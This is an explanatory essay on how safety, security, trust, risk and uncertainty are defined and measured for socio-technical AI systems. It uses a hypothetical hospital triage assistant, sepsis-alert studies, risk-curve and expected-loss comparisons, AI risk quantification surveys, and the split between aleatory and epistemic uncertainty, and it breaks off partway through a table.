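# Safety, security, trust, risk and uncertainty in socio-technical AI systems: the concepts and the frameworks that connect them

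## The five terms and the systems they describe

Safety, security, trust, risk and uncertainty are the words people most often use when they judge whether an AI system is fit for work in a hospital, a company or a government office. The five overlap in ordinary speech, but specialists use them more narrowly. Safety engineers, computer security specialists, risk analysts, decision theorists and philosophers each developed technical meanings for their own problems, and those meanings are not always consistent. A hospital can receive one report that its new software is safe and another that it is insecure, and both can be correct.

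### Socio-technical systems

A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, rules, organisations and surroundings that determine what it does in use. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, traced the idea to 1949, when he and colleagues at the Tavistock Institute in London began to study a Yorkshire coal mine. Mechanisation had split most mining into single tasks under close supervision, but in one new seam the miners had formed groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely managed themselves. Trist found few accidents and high output there. He concluded that performance depends on the fit between people and equipment, so studying either alone would miss the cause.

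Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, later measured this by comparing two coal faces in the same seam with the same cutting technology. On the first, 38 men worked in 14 groups, and each group earned its pay from one task. The men who shovelled coal also set the roof supports, but their pay depended on tonnage, and they worried little about how the supports would affect the next shift. On the second face, 41 men shared all the tasks and split the pay equally. Men missed 6.8% of possible shifts because of accidents on the first face and 3.2% on the second. The researchers held that this single comparison established the direction of the effect, but perhaps not its size. Absence is also an imperfect measure of accidents, since a man in a worse job may stay at home longer after a small injury.

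Hospital software allows a similar comparison today. Epic, a US vendor of electronic patient records, sells a model that scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed its second version through 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to raise the alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait until 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss more cases even if the code worked correctly. Laboratory speed also mattered because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and this affected between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. Each health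 system had tuned the model on its own past patients, so the four were not running identical software, and some also treated sicker patients than others.

How staff respond to a warning matters as much as its accuracy. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations scored the first version of Epic's sepsis model from 0.47 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet one hospital team that tested an Epic sepsis warning on about 600 patients came to think it unethical to withhold it from anyone in the emergency department, as its members recount in AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*. The team had first studied every step of the hospital's response to sepsis, and notifications to pharmacists shortened the wait for antibiotics. The members were describing their own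 project, so their account calls for some caution. Independent evidence from England is more mixed. Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, found a clear fall in deaths at only one hospital trust after adjusting for patient mix, admission patterns and earlier trends. Their interviews with staff suggested that good staffing and round-the-clock outreach teams made alerts more useful. But the trusts also used different alert rules, so the study cannot separate the effect of the organisation from that of the tool.

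Selbst and colleagues warned in 2019, according to *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), against assuming that a system will transfer to a new setting unless someone rebuilds the organisational supports around it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further, arguing that AI safety is not a property of models at all. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it. The disagreement partly reflects two kinds of work. McDermid, Jia and Habli observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, while researchers on the most advanced general models mostly study dangers that do not depend on one application, such as a model helping people make bombs. The reply is right that a flaw can travel with a model, but when the harm depends on a nurse's decision,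 nobody can judge its size from the model alone.

### A hospital triage assistant

A hypothetical hospital network uses an AI assistant for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The assistant ranks 100,000 patients a year based on their records. Nurses decide whom to treat first, managers set staffing, and an outside vendor updates the model.

Suppose that the assistant ranks a woman with early sepsis too low. In one of the network's hospitals, a nurse re-examines everyone in the waiting room every half hour, notices that the woman is getting worse and moves her up, so she loses twenty minutes. In another hospital, which runs the same model and receives the same wrong ranking, managers cut the night shift after the assistant arrived. Nobody there looks at the bottom of the list until morning, and the woman may die.

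Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, name five attributes of socio-technical AI systems: interdependence, complexity, emergence, non-linearity and adaptability. Emergence means that the parts together produce behaviour nobody would expect from them separately. One of their examples is complacency, which can arise when a very reliable AI system is combined with untrained, inattentive operators. At the triage desk, a better model could therefore lead to less checking. Non-linearity means that effects are out of proportion to causes, as when a small sensor fault and an operator's slight doubt together lead the operator to ignore a critical warning.

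A system's boundary is partly a choice. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021), a University of York study, points out that people draw the boundary to suit their purpose, and that different parties may see the "same" system differently. The vendor may count only the software as the system and treat night staffing as part of the environment, while the hospital's managers include staffing, which they can change.

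### Harm, hazard, threat and probability

Harm, in the widest sense, is damage to something people value. Official definitions are narrower. The 1999 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the writers of international standards on safety, defined harm as "physical injury" or damage to health, property or the environment. Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in an international electrotechnical vocabulary, keeps that wording. The 2014 edition of the guide dropped the word "physical"; IADC Lexicon's *Harm* quotes both versions. The York study counts only injury and damage to people's health, whether direct or indirect. Under that definition, a leak of the triage patients' records is a harm only if it later affects someone's health.

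Such choices change the figures. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports studies in which AI tools rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were. The 2% figure may be low partly because the researchers behind it used a stricter definition, tied to harm. No study in the review reported a serious adverse event due to the AI.

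A hazard is a condition or source that can lead to harm, or a "potential source of harm" in Electropedia's *hazard* (2013). Fire and toxic chemicals are familiar examples, but information can also be a hazard. In the triage case, the hazard is a low ranking that nobody checks. A threat is also a source of harm, usually an actor who may intend it. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018), a scholarly association, notes in its glossary that people speak of threats mostly in security work, though also of the threat of an earthquake. Someone who plans to alter patient records for money is a threat to the hospital network, but a tired clerk who mistypes a blood pressure is not usually called one, even though the patient may suffer the same harm.

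Probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses uncertainty, variation or belief and obeys the rules of the probability calculus. What the number refers to is another matter, and the same glossary separates three main readings:

- In the classical reading, which requires equally likely outcomes, it is the number of outcomes in which the event occurs divided by the number of all outcomes, as with dice.
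- In the frequentist reading, it is the share of cases in which the event would occur if the situation repeated without end.
- In the subjective reading, it is a degree of belief. To give an event a probability of 0.02 is to be as unsure of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 2% of the balls are red.

A 2% chance that the assistant ranks an urgent patient too low makes sense as a frequency, because there are many patients to count. There is no long series of identical updates, so a 2% chance that next week's update will damage the rankings is closer to a judgement. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that people had often compared the dispute between these two views of probability to a religious war.

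### The five terms in brief

With those words in place, each of the main terms fits in a sentence.

- Risk, the subject of risk analysis, is what may go wrong, how severe it would be and how uncertain it is.
- Uncertainty, a central concept of decision theory, is not knowing a quantity, an outcome or the right model of a situation.
- Safety, in the dominant sense in safety engineering, is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm.
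- Security, in the dominant sense in computer security, is protection against harm that intelligent actors intend.
- Trust, which philosophers and psychologists study, is an attitude of someone who relies on a person or thing and accepts being vulnerable to it.

The definitions depend on one another. Safety is defined in terms of risk and someone's judgement of how much risk is acceptable, and the definition of risk includes uncertainty.

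Suppose the vendor updates the triage model on a Sunday night. The update raises five questions, and a good answer to one leaves the others unanswered. A risk analyst would ask what could go wrong and how badly. A decision theorist would ask how managers should choose when they know so little about the new version. A safety engineer would ask whether the remaining risk is tolerable with weekend staffing, and a security specialist would want proof that the update came from the vendor. On Monday morning, a nurse has to decide whether to act on the model's ranking without checking it.

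### Separating a concept from its measures

Early in its history, the Society for Risk Analysis appointed a committee on definitions. Gratt (1989) reported in *The Definition of Risk and Associated Terminology for Risk Analysis* that the members expected to agree easily on the common terms, but after about two years they had no consensus on risk, hazard, risk analysis or risk assessment. According to Kaplan, the committee gave up after four years. In its final report, it suggested that it might be better not to define risk, and asked authors to explain clearly what they meant by the term.

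Rausand and Haugen, in a textbook chapter also titled *The Words of Risk Analysis*, suggest that one reason is that many disciplines study risk, each with its own starting point and vocabulary. People also use the word loosely in everyday speech. Kaplan thought such confusion so common that he proposed two half-joking "theorems": half the world's problems come from people using the same words with different meanings, and the other half come from people using different words with the same meaning.

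A later committee of the society, led by the risk researcher Terje Aven, began in 2014 by assuming that a single set of definitions was not realistic. It allowed several definitions of a term, provided each was logical, precise and understandable. It also separated each concept from the ways of measuring it. For risk, the glossary has seven broad definitions and a separate list of measures, with the warning that none of the measures is risk itself.

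Distinguishing the concept of risk from a measure of it can prevent confusion. A hospital manager might report that the triage assistant will contribute to an expected 1.2 deaths a year, which is a measure. A colleague can share the manager's concept of risk and still object that an average doesn't show the rare bad update that affects every patient at once. Without the distinction, the two might think they disagree about what risk is.

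However, readers must choose among the glossary's definitions, and it has no entry for trust. An organisation that has to act may need firmer definitions. The British product safety regulator, OPSS, wrote its own lexicon using the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts works towards consensus over several rounds. A regulator can ask its staff to use one definition of hazard, whereas a scholarly society has no such authority over a whole field.

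### What a conceptual framework should do

A conceptual framework is a set of concepts with stated relations between them that lets people describe a class of problems in the same way. It doesn't have to predict anything, so experiments may never prove it true or false, but people can still judge it by four criteria. Its definitions should be clear enough that two readers would classify the same case the same way. It should state how the concepts relate, including which depend on others. Its measures should be usable by people with ordinary data and time. Finally, it should change decisions, such as how a hospital handles staffing, purchasing and monitoring, rather than only add vocabulary.

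The York study, a fair example of an early framework, distinguishes a governance layer, which includes laws and standards, from a management layer and a layer of tasks and technology. It traces many failures to interactions between these layers. In the triage case, a waiting-time target, a staffing cut and a flawed ranking might each be tolerable alone but not together. McDermid and colleagues define their terms and relations carefully, and say plainly that they do not offer a complete and validated method. Attendees at two workshops, which drew 131 participants from 20 countries, found the framework broadly helpful. This is some evidence that the framework is clear, but much weaker evidence that it would change anyone's decisions.

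*The Missing Variable* is more ambitious about measurement. The usual formula for risk lists accident scenarios with their likelihoods and consequences. Flehmig and colleagues add a factor for "socio-technical alignment", or STA:

R = STA × {scenario, likelihood, consequence}

The STA factor is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means the AI system, its operators and the organisation fit together well, which lowers the risk, while a value above 1 means they fit together badly, which raises it. STA combines technical, human and organisational scores for properties such as transparency, operator competence and safety culture.

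The definition is reasonably clear, but STA's relation to the rest of the formula is doubtful. Untrained nurses make accidents more likely, so an analyst who has already included them in the likelihoods would count them again in STA. The measure is even weaker, because the definition lists three components without a rule for combining them. Two careful teams could assess the same hospital and get 0.8 and 1.3, so one would report that the organisation reduces the risk and the other that it increases it.

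The proposal is more useful for making decisions. Flehmig and colleagues applied it to a ship-fuelling system in which an AI model predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread. They argue that, with the traditional formula, adding software to monitor the model will typically appear to lower the risk, and an analyst can easily overlook whether the operators are competent to use that software. A hospital manager with money for either monitoring software or nurse training faces much the same choice, and could use the three headings as a checklist without calculating STA.

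## Risk: scenarios, probabilities and consequences

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a list of scenarios, likelihoods and consequences, to which Flehmig and colleagues later added their alignment factor. Kaplan and Garrick, US consultants who worked on nuclear safety, thought the common definition of risk as expected loss left out too much. Both definitions remain in use, and they can lead a hospital to different decisions on the same facts.

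### Expected loss

To find the expected loss, an analyst multiplies the probability of each harmful outcome by its size and adds up the results:

expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

The unit of risk depends on how probability and consequences are measured. For example, TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, combines a yearly probability with damage in money to get a risk in euros per year. For a triage assistant, deaths per year is a more natural unit.

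Many AI researchers have adopted this definition. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems continuously, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour. *R-BED* (2026) breaks expected loss into three factors: the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm despite the controls around the system, and the average severity of that harm. This division is useful because different people can change different factors. The vendor can make wrong rankings rarer, while a nurse who re-examines waiting patients makes it less likely that a wrong ranking hurts anyone. *R-BED* also includes harm that occurs without any failure. For example, a man with a broken wrist whom the assistant correctly ranks last might still spend nine hours in pain because the hospital has too few doctors.

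A probability also means little unless it is clear what counts as one event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that an AI system that looks harmless per interaction can look dangerous per year. If the triage assistant misses 1 patient in 10,000, it is very unlikely to miss any given patient but practically certain to miss at least one in a year with 100,000 patients.

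### Two designs with the same expected loss

Suppose the vendor offers the hospital network two designs. Design A misses 1 patient in 10,000, or 10 a year, by ranking an urgent patient too low without anyone noticing in time. A fifth of these patients die, so the expected loss is 2 deaths a year. Design B makes no such errors in normal use, but each year there is a 1-in-100 chance that a faulty update goes unnoticed and kills 200 patients. Its expected loss is also 2 deaths a year.

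Kaplan and Garrick would ask three questions about each design: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet, made up of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x. The risk is the whole set:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1 to N

They preferred to call risk "probability and consequence" instead of "probability times consequence", because multiplication makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent small loss. For design A, the main scenario is a single wrong ranking, which happens about 10 times a year and kills the patient in one case out of five. For design B, it is a faulty update, which has a 1% chance per year and would kill 200 patients.

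Writing out the two scenarios shows that they need different precautions. The network could reduce the risk of design B by trying each update in one hospital first and keeping the old version ready, but neither step would help the patients whom design A misses. A manager who knew only that both designs lead to 2 deaths a year could not tell which precaution to choose.

Kaplan and Garrick also turned the triplets into a graph, the risk curve. For each level of damage, it gives the probability of suffering at least that much. The table shows a few points on the two designs' curves, assuming that design A's errors are independent of each other.

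| Deaths in one year | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 86% | 1% |
| At least 5 | 5% | 1% |
| At least 10 | 0.005% | 1% |
| At least 200 | practically 0 | 1% |

Design A is worse at the top of the table and design B at the bottom. Kaplan and Garrick held that neither of two such risks is simply bigger. An analyst can put both on one scale by assigning a value to each level of damage and averaging, but "only at the cost of a great loss of information".

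The curves also affect what the hospital can learn from experience. Over ten years, managers would see about 20 deaths under design A and, with 90% probability, none under design B. A network that tried both designs for that long and compared the records would very probably choose B and consider the choice obvious.

Expected loss still has a reasonable defence. It counts every death equally, whether people die one at a time or together, and many people would call that fair. The average is also all that matters for a single patient, since her chance of dying because of the assistant is 1 in 50,000 a year under either design. In its glossary, the Society for Risk Analysis similarly calls expected consequences "informative for large populations and individual risk, but not otherwise". The network's managers fall under "otherwise" because they run one network and would face either an ordinary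 year or a catastrophe, not the average of the two. Two hundred deaths from one cause might also close emergency departments and harm more patients, in which case a figure of 200 deaths would understate the consequence.

The triplets have their own weakness, because nobody can list every scenario. Critics raised this against the Reactor Safety Study, a US government assessment of nuclear power published in 1975. Kaplan and Garrick answered that analysts should add a category for all the scenarios they have not thought of, and estimate its probability using the fact that none of them has happened so far. This solves only part of the problem, because that fact is some evidence of how often unlisted scenarios occur, but not of how much damage they would do.

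### The knowledge behind the numbers

Kaplan and Garrick proposed a second version of their definition to show how confident an analyst is in a risk curve. It treats the frequency of each scenario as uncertain and gives it a probability distribution, which produces a family of curves. For example, an analyst might be 90% confident that faulty updates occur no more than once in 20 years, and 50% confident that they occur no more than once in 100 years. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats such a family as the most sophisticated of five levels of analysis, the simplest of which is identifying the worst case.

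The hospital can learn the risk of triage design A much more easily than that of design B. If it reviews its cases properly, one year of records can show whether design A misses 10 patients or 50. For design B, suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of a faulty update is 1 in 100 or 1 in 20. Ten years without a faulty update should raise her confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 60%. If the higher figure is right, design B causes 10 expected deaths a year, five times as many as design A.

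Terje Aven, who led the committee behind the Society for Risk Analysis glossary, makes this knowledge part of the description of risk. He describes risk by three things, (C′, Q, K):

- C′ is the set of consequences that the analyst has chosen to consider.
- Q is a measure of uncertainty about them, usually a probability.
- K is the background knowledge that supports C′ and Q, including a judgement of how strong that knowledge is.

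For design A, K might be a year of reviewed cases from the network's own hospitals. For design B, it might be the vendor's account of its testing, plus an assumption that night staff would notice if the rankings stopped making sense. Both descriptions can include the same estimate of 2 expected deaths, but a manager who reads the second would know to question the assumption about night staff.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) stresses that the strength of knowledge is not a measure of the analyst's ability. A careful team may have little evidence, and saying so helps managers decide whether to collect more data or change their plans. But K has no unit, so two careful teams could agree on the probability and the number of deaths and still disagree on whether their knowledge is strong. (C′, Q, K) contains no rule for settling that disagreement, but it is still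 better to report a disputed judgement than to hide it.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk much more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The definition doesn't include probability, and the effect need not be bad. The Society for Risk Analysis notes that the definition can be interpreted in several ways. One interpretation treats it as a special case of "consequences and associated uncertainties", with the consequences judged against the objectives.

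This breadth lets an organisation discuss a budget overrun, a lawsuit and a dangerous ranking in the same meeting. It also means that what counts as a risk depends on whose objectives are included. If the network's only stated objective is to see every patient within four hours, a patient who is seen on time and sent home with undetected sepsis does not affect that objective. ISO's definition covers safety only if someone has first made patients' survival an objective.

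### Risk in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use "risk" as a technical term for average prediction error, which can mislead anyone who comes from safety work. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, set out the standard definition. A model h takes information about a case, X, and predicts an answer, which developers compare with the correct answer, Y. A loss function L gives a number for how wrong the prediction is, such as the square of the difference. The model's risk is its expected loss over the whole distribution of cases:

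R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

Nobody knows that whole distribution, so developers use the average over m examples that they have. This is the empirical risk:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + L(h(x₂), y₂) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

In the triage example, xᵢ is the record of past patient i, h(xᵢ) is the urgency the model predicts, and yᵢ is how urgent the case turned out to be. Training is largely a search for the h that makes this average small. Varshney and Alemzadeh say this method automatically makes harm less likely in many applications, since a model that makes fewer errors usually hurts fewer people.

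The two can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the current model ranks 5,000 of 100,000 past patients wrongly. In 4,990 cases, it ranks someone too high, which mostly wastes a nurse's time, and in 10 cases it ranks an urgent patient too low. A new version makes only 3,000 errors, but it ranks 30 urgent patients too low. If every error counts as a loss of 1, the empirical risk falls from 0.05 to 0.03. If one in five urgent patients ranked too low dies, the expected deaths rise from 2 to 6. The vendor could truthfully announce that the update reduces risk by 40%, even though it triples the expected deaths.

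One remedy is a better loss function. If each missed urgent patient counts as much as 1,000 other errors, the current model scores about 0.15 and the new one 0.33, which puts them in the right order. But somebody has to choose that weight, and a weight that suits a patient with sepsis would be far too high for a patient with a sprained ankle. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that realistic losses may depend on the case as well as on the error.

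They also describe three problems that no choice of weights removes. The training examples may come from a different population than the patients who later arrive. Some kinds of patient may be so rare in the data that the model's answers about them rest on its built-in assumptions. Finally, a small hospital that sees only a few cases may get much worse results than the average over endless future cases. Design B adds another problem, because a faulty update replaces the model. Developers who measured a low empirical risk for the old version would have learned nothing about the new one.

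### Whether risk exists in the world

None of these definitions settles whether risk exists independently of the people assessing it. Some people treat risk as a property of the world, like weight, which experts measure well or badly. Others hold that it exists only relative to what someone knows and values.

Kaplan and Garrick argued for the second view with a case from Los Angeles, where some people had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching into the mailbox was no risk, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the phrase "perceived risk" because it suggests that there is also an absolute risk. Whenever people try to specify that absolute risk, they wrote, it "always ends up being somebody else's perceived risk".

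The best reply is that the man was wrong. If he later found out about the snake, he could say that the mailbox had been dangerous all along, which would make little sense if the risk had depended on what he knew at the time. Similarly, if risk were only relative to knowledge, the hospital's managers could keep it low by never reviewing missed cases. Design A misses a certain share of patients whether or not anybody counts them, and an expert who puts that share at one in a million is mistaken.

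But a frequency requires a series of repeated cases, and someone must decide what stays the same from one case to the next. Suppose that in design B the vendor has already written next month's faulty update but hasn't sent it. Nearly all repetitions that start from today, with the bad code on the vendor's server, end in disaster. Among repetitions that start a year earlier, before anyone wrote the code, perhaps one in a hundred does. Both frequencies are correct, and no fact about the world makes one of them the real risk. People choose between them according to what they know and which decision they face.

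Kaplan and Garrick took a position between the two views. They thought that risk depends on the evidence, but that two rational people with identical evidence must assess it identically, whatever their personality or taste. This is more convincing for design A, where a year of records would lead most people to nearly the same figure, than for design B, where reasonable people can start from different assumptions and there is too little evidence to bring them to agreement.

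A change in what people value can reverse a comparison of risks. Two designs with equal expected deaths can differ greatly in expected years of life lost if design A mostly misses people in their thirties and a faulty update to design B would mostly kill people in their nineties. Values can also influence the probability that people report. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* observes that a cautious assessor may use the upper end of an estimate, while one who wants to avoid needless regulation may use the lower end. People choose what a measure of risk counts and over which cases, but once they have agreed on this, the result is no longer up to them, and some measurements are better than others.

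### How far researchers have put numbers on AI risks

Nuclear engineers have calculated risks in detail since the Reactor Safety Study, which broke large accidents down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined those probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain why this method is hard to apply to the most advanced AI systems. It assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system may fail, but general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings. After a workshop with 22 experts, they reported no consensus on the best current method.

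The data are also poor. According to Jackson and colleagues, benchmarks test whether an AI system has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to misuse it. Incident reports leave out a lot, and experts struggle to give informed estimates without data from benchmarks and incidents. Even simple models need many assumptions. Ten uncertain quantities form 45 pairs, any of which may be correlated, but most current models treat the quantities as independent.

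When AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, the estimated probability of harm can be very sensitive to the chance of a harmful action at each step. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates the probability of at least one harmful action as 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, where h is that chance and T is the number of steps before someone reviews the work. After 100 steps, the probability is about 10% if h is 1 in 1,000 and about 1% if h is 1 in 10,000. Harmful actions are rare and attackers keep changing their methods, so there is little reliable data for estimating h.

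When data are missing, researchers can ask experts for estimates. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts on average saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues say these figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

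The figures are also difficult to combine because the categories overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could belong to at least two of them. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but the overlap means it could be much lower. In Aven's terms, the survey gives a measure of uncertainty (Q) for each risk, but the background knowledge (K) behind it is fairly weak.

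Researchers have modelled cybercrime in more detail, as there is some history to work from. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. For each, it multiplies together the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per success. Nine human experts estimated how AI would change these factors for one type of ransomware attack, and language models playing the part of experts did the same for all nine kinds of attack. A computer then drew random combinations from the estimates to produce a range of yearly losses.

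In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected losses. The size of the increase is much less certain. In the ransomware model, the human experts' estimate could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The two groups nearly agreed on probabilities, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. Because the model multiplies its factors, two 70% gaps are enough for an elevenfold difference. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They see the main benefit in showing experts exactly where they disagree, which the comparison between the two groups does well.

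Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, went further and calculated one total for the whole world. They asked how much cybercrime would grow if the public had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Their calculation has three steps:

1. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.
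2. They divide this sum among ten types of attack, each with a yearly number of attempts, a probability of success and a cost per success. For example, 50,000 attempts to take over large companies' networks, with a 50% success rate and a cost of $4 million each, make $100 billion.
3. They estimate how many attempts AI would add and how often these would succeed, and leave the cost per success unchanged.

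The result is $67.9 billion of additional expected harm a year. The starting figure alone makes this very uncertain, because the result is proportional to it. The ends of that figure's confidence interval give about $14 billion and $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues also assume that AI doesn't help defenders, but about 73% of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented all of the additional harm from these crimes, $18 billion would remain.

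The weakest input to the total is probably the third step, the extra attacks that AI causes. The best evidence for it is a test on a simulated company network, where Mythos Preview completed a full 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The test doesn't measure how many criminals would use the model or how often they would succeed against real companies. Anterola and colleagues chose those values themselves, and they also adjusted the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion. They describe all of these inputs as illustrative.

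Their only strong claim is therefore that public access to such a model would cause more than $1 billion a year in additional harm. This claim is much safer than the $67.9 billion estimate because, even with the lowest starting figure, it would be wrong only if they had overestimated the effect of AI by a factor of about fourteen. They use the same formula for biological weapons but give no number, because they found too little evidence to estimate its inputs.

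## Uncertainty: what the probabilities leave out

Anterola and colleagues could not give a probability for AI-assisted biological weapons, so decision theorists would say that anyone who has to plan for them faces uncertainty rather than risk.

### Known and unknown probabilities

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure, by calculation or from statistics, and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. An insurer can estimate from records of past fires how many houses in a city will burn down next year, but someone launching an entirely new product has no comparable cases to count.

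The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the terms in much the same way. In *Safe Design* (2006), he says that people decide under risk when they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and under uncertainty when they don't know them or know them too imprecisely. For example, people bet at roulette under risk but choose between two dinner parties under uncertainty. This sense of "risk" is much narrower than the one risk analysts use, which includes uncertainty.

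Hansson thinks clear cases of known probabilities hardly exist outside textbooks and casinos. Engineers who treat a decision as one under risk have chosen to simplify it. They may know from experience how often a component fails, but not whether it will fail as often in a new setting. People's reactions to a new design are even harder to predict. When cars got better brakes, some drivers drove faster or braked later. Before a hospital installs a triage assistant, it cannot give a meaningful probability that its nurses will check patients less often.

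The probabilities of extreme events are hard to estimate even with plenty of data. Two different probability curves often fit measurements of a material's strength equally well. They give nearly the same probabilities for ordinary values but can give very different ones for the rare values that make a bridge collapse. Similarly, ten years of arrival records would help the hospital network estimate demand on a normal Monday, but would be of little use for estimating the worst night in a century.

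### Whether every uncertainty is a probability

Varshney and Alemzadeh distinguish risk from uncertainty, but acknowledge that some decision theorists think probabilities can capture all uncertainty. This is the usual view of Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in.

Their main argument uses a bet, in the form of a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. In one definition that the Society for Risk Analysis lists, your probability for the event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. A manager may say that she has no idea whether Sunday's update will damage the rankings, but she still has to install it or refuse it. If she would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of damage and refuse a 1-in-10 chance, her limit is somewhere in between, and her choice shows whether she thinks the chance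 is above or below it. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti added that people whose prices break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

The best reply is that the definition assumes a single price. The manager might be willing to buy the ticket for at most 1 cent and sell it for at least 10 cents, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Nobody can exploit her, and the gap between the two prices shows how little she knows. Some theorists therefore represent her belief as a range, here from 1% to 10%.

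Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 why a single probability may leave something out. In his example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because red and black would each need a chance below 50% in the unknown urn.

Bayesians can answer that these people are making a mistake. They can also represent the difference between the urns, since ten draws with replacement would change their beliefs about the unknown urn but not about the known one. For a single bet, not knowing what one urn contains is a poor reason to pay more to bet on the other, and the Bayesians have the stronger case. Their case is weaker when an analyst reports to somebody else, because the reader can't tell from "50%" which urn it describes. Reporting the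 background knowledge, Aven's K, along with the probability would tell them. Nobody can assign a probability to an event that nobody has thought of.

### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation between cases, and more knowledge of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that people could in principle obtain. The usual term for aleatory in machine-learning papers is "aleatoric".

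Suppose that 3 in 100 patients with a certain age, temperature and set of symptoms have sepsis. A model given only these details can't identify which three, even if its estimate of the share is exact, so the uncertainty about each patient is aleatory. If the hospital has seen only 20 such patients, it also can't tell whether the share is 3% or 10%, and this uncertainty is epistemic. More records of the same kind would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

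*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring both aleatoric uncertainty (from chance) and epistemic uncertainty (from lack of knowledge), notes that developers can reduce aleatoric uncertainty by adding new measurements to the data. A blood test might provide such a measurement. A coin toss is the classic example of chance, but someone who knew every physical detail of the toss could predict it better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses this example to argue that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have a clear meaning only within a particular model of the situation.

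### Splitting a prediction's uncertainty in two

Developers often estimate the two kinds with a formula from information theory. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. If p is the predicted probability that a patient is urgent, the entropy in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 0 when the prediction is certain and 1 when p is 50%. The developers train several versions of a model on the same data, for example from different random starting points, and average their predictions. They then divide the entropy of that average into two parts:

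H(y) = E[H(y | θ)] + I(y; θ)

Here y is the outcome and θ is the version of the model. The expected entropy, E[H(y | θ)], is the average entropy of the versions' separate predictions. It represents aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the developers knew which version was right. The mutual information, I(y; θ), is how much the developers would learn about the outcome by finding out which version was right. It represents epistemic uncertainty and is large when the versions disagree.

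The table applies the formula to two patients and two versions of the triage model.

| | Version 1: urgent | Version 2: urgent | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with stomach pain | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
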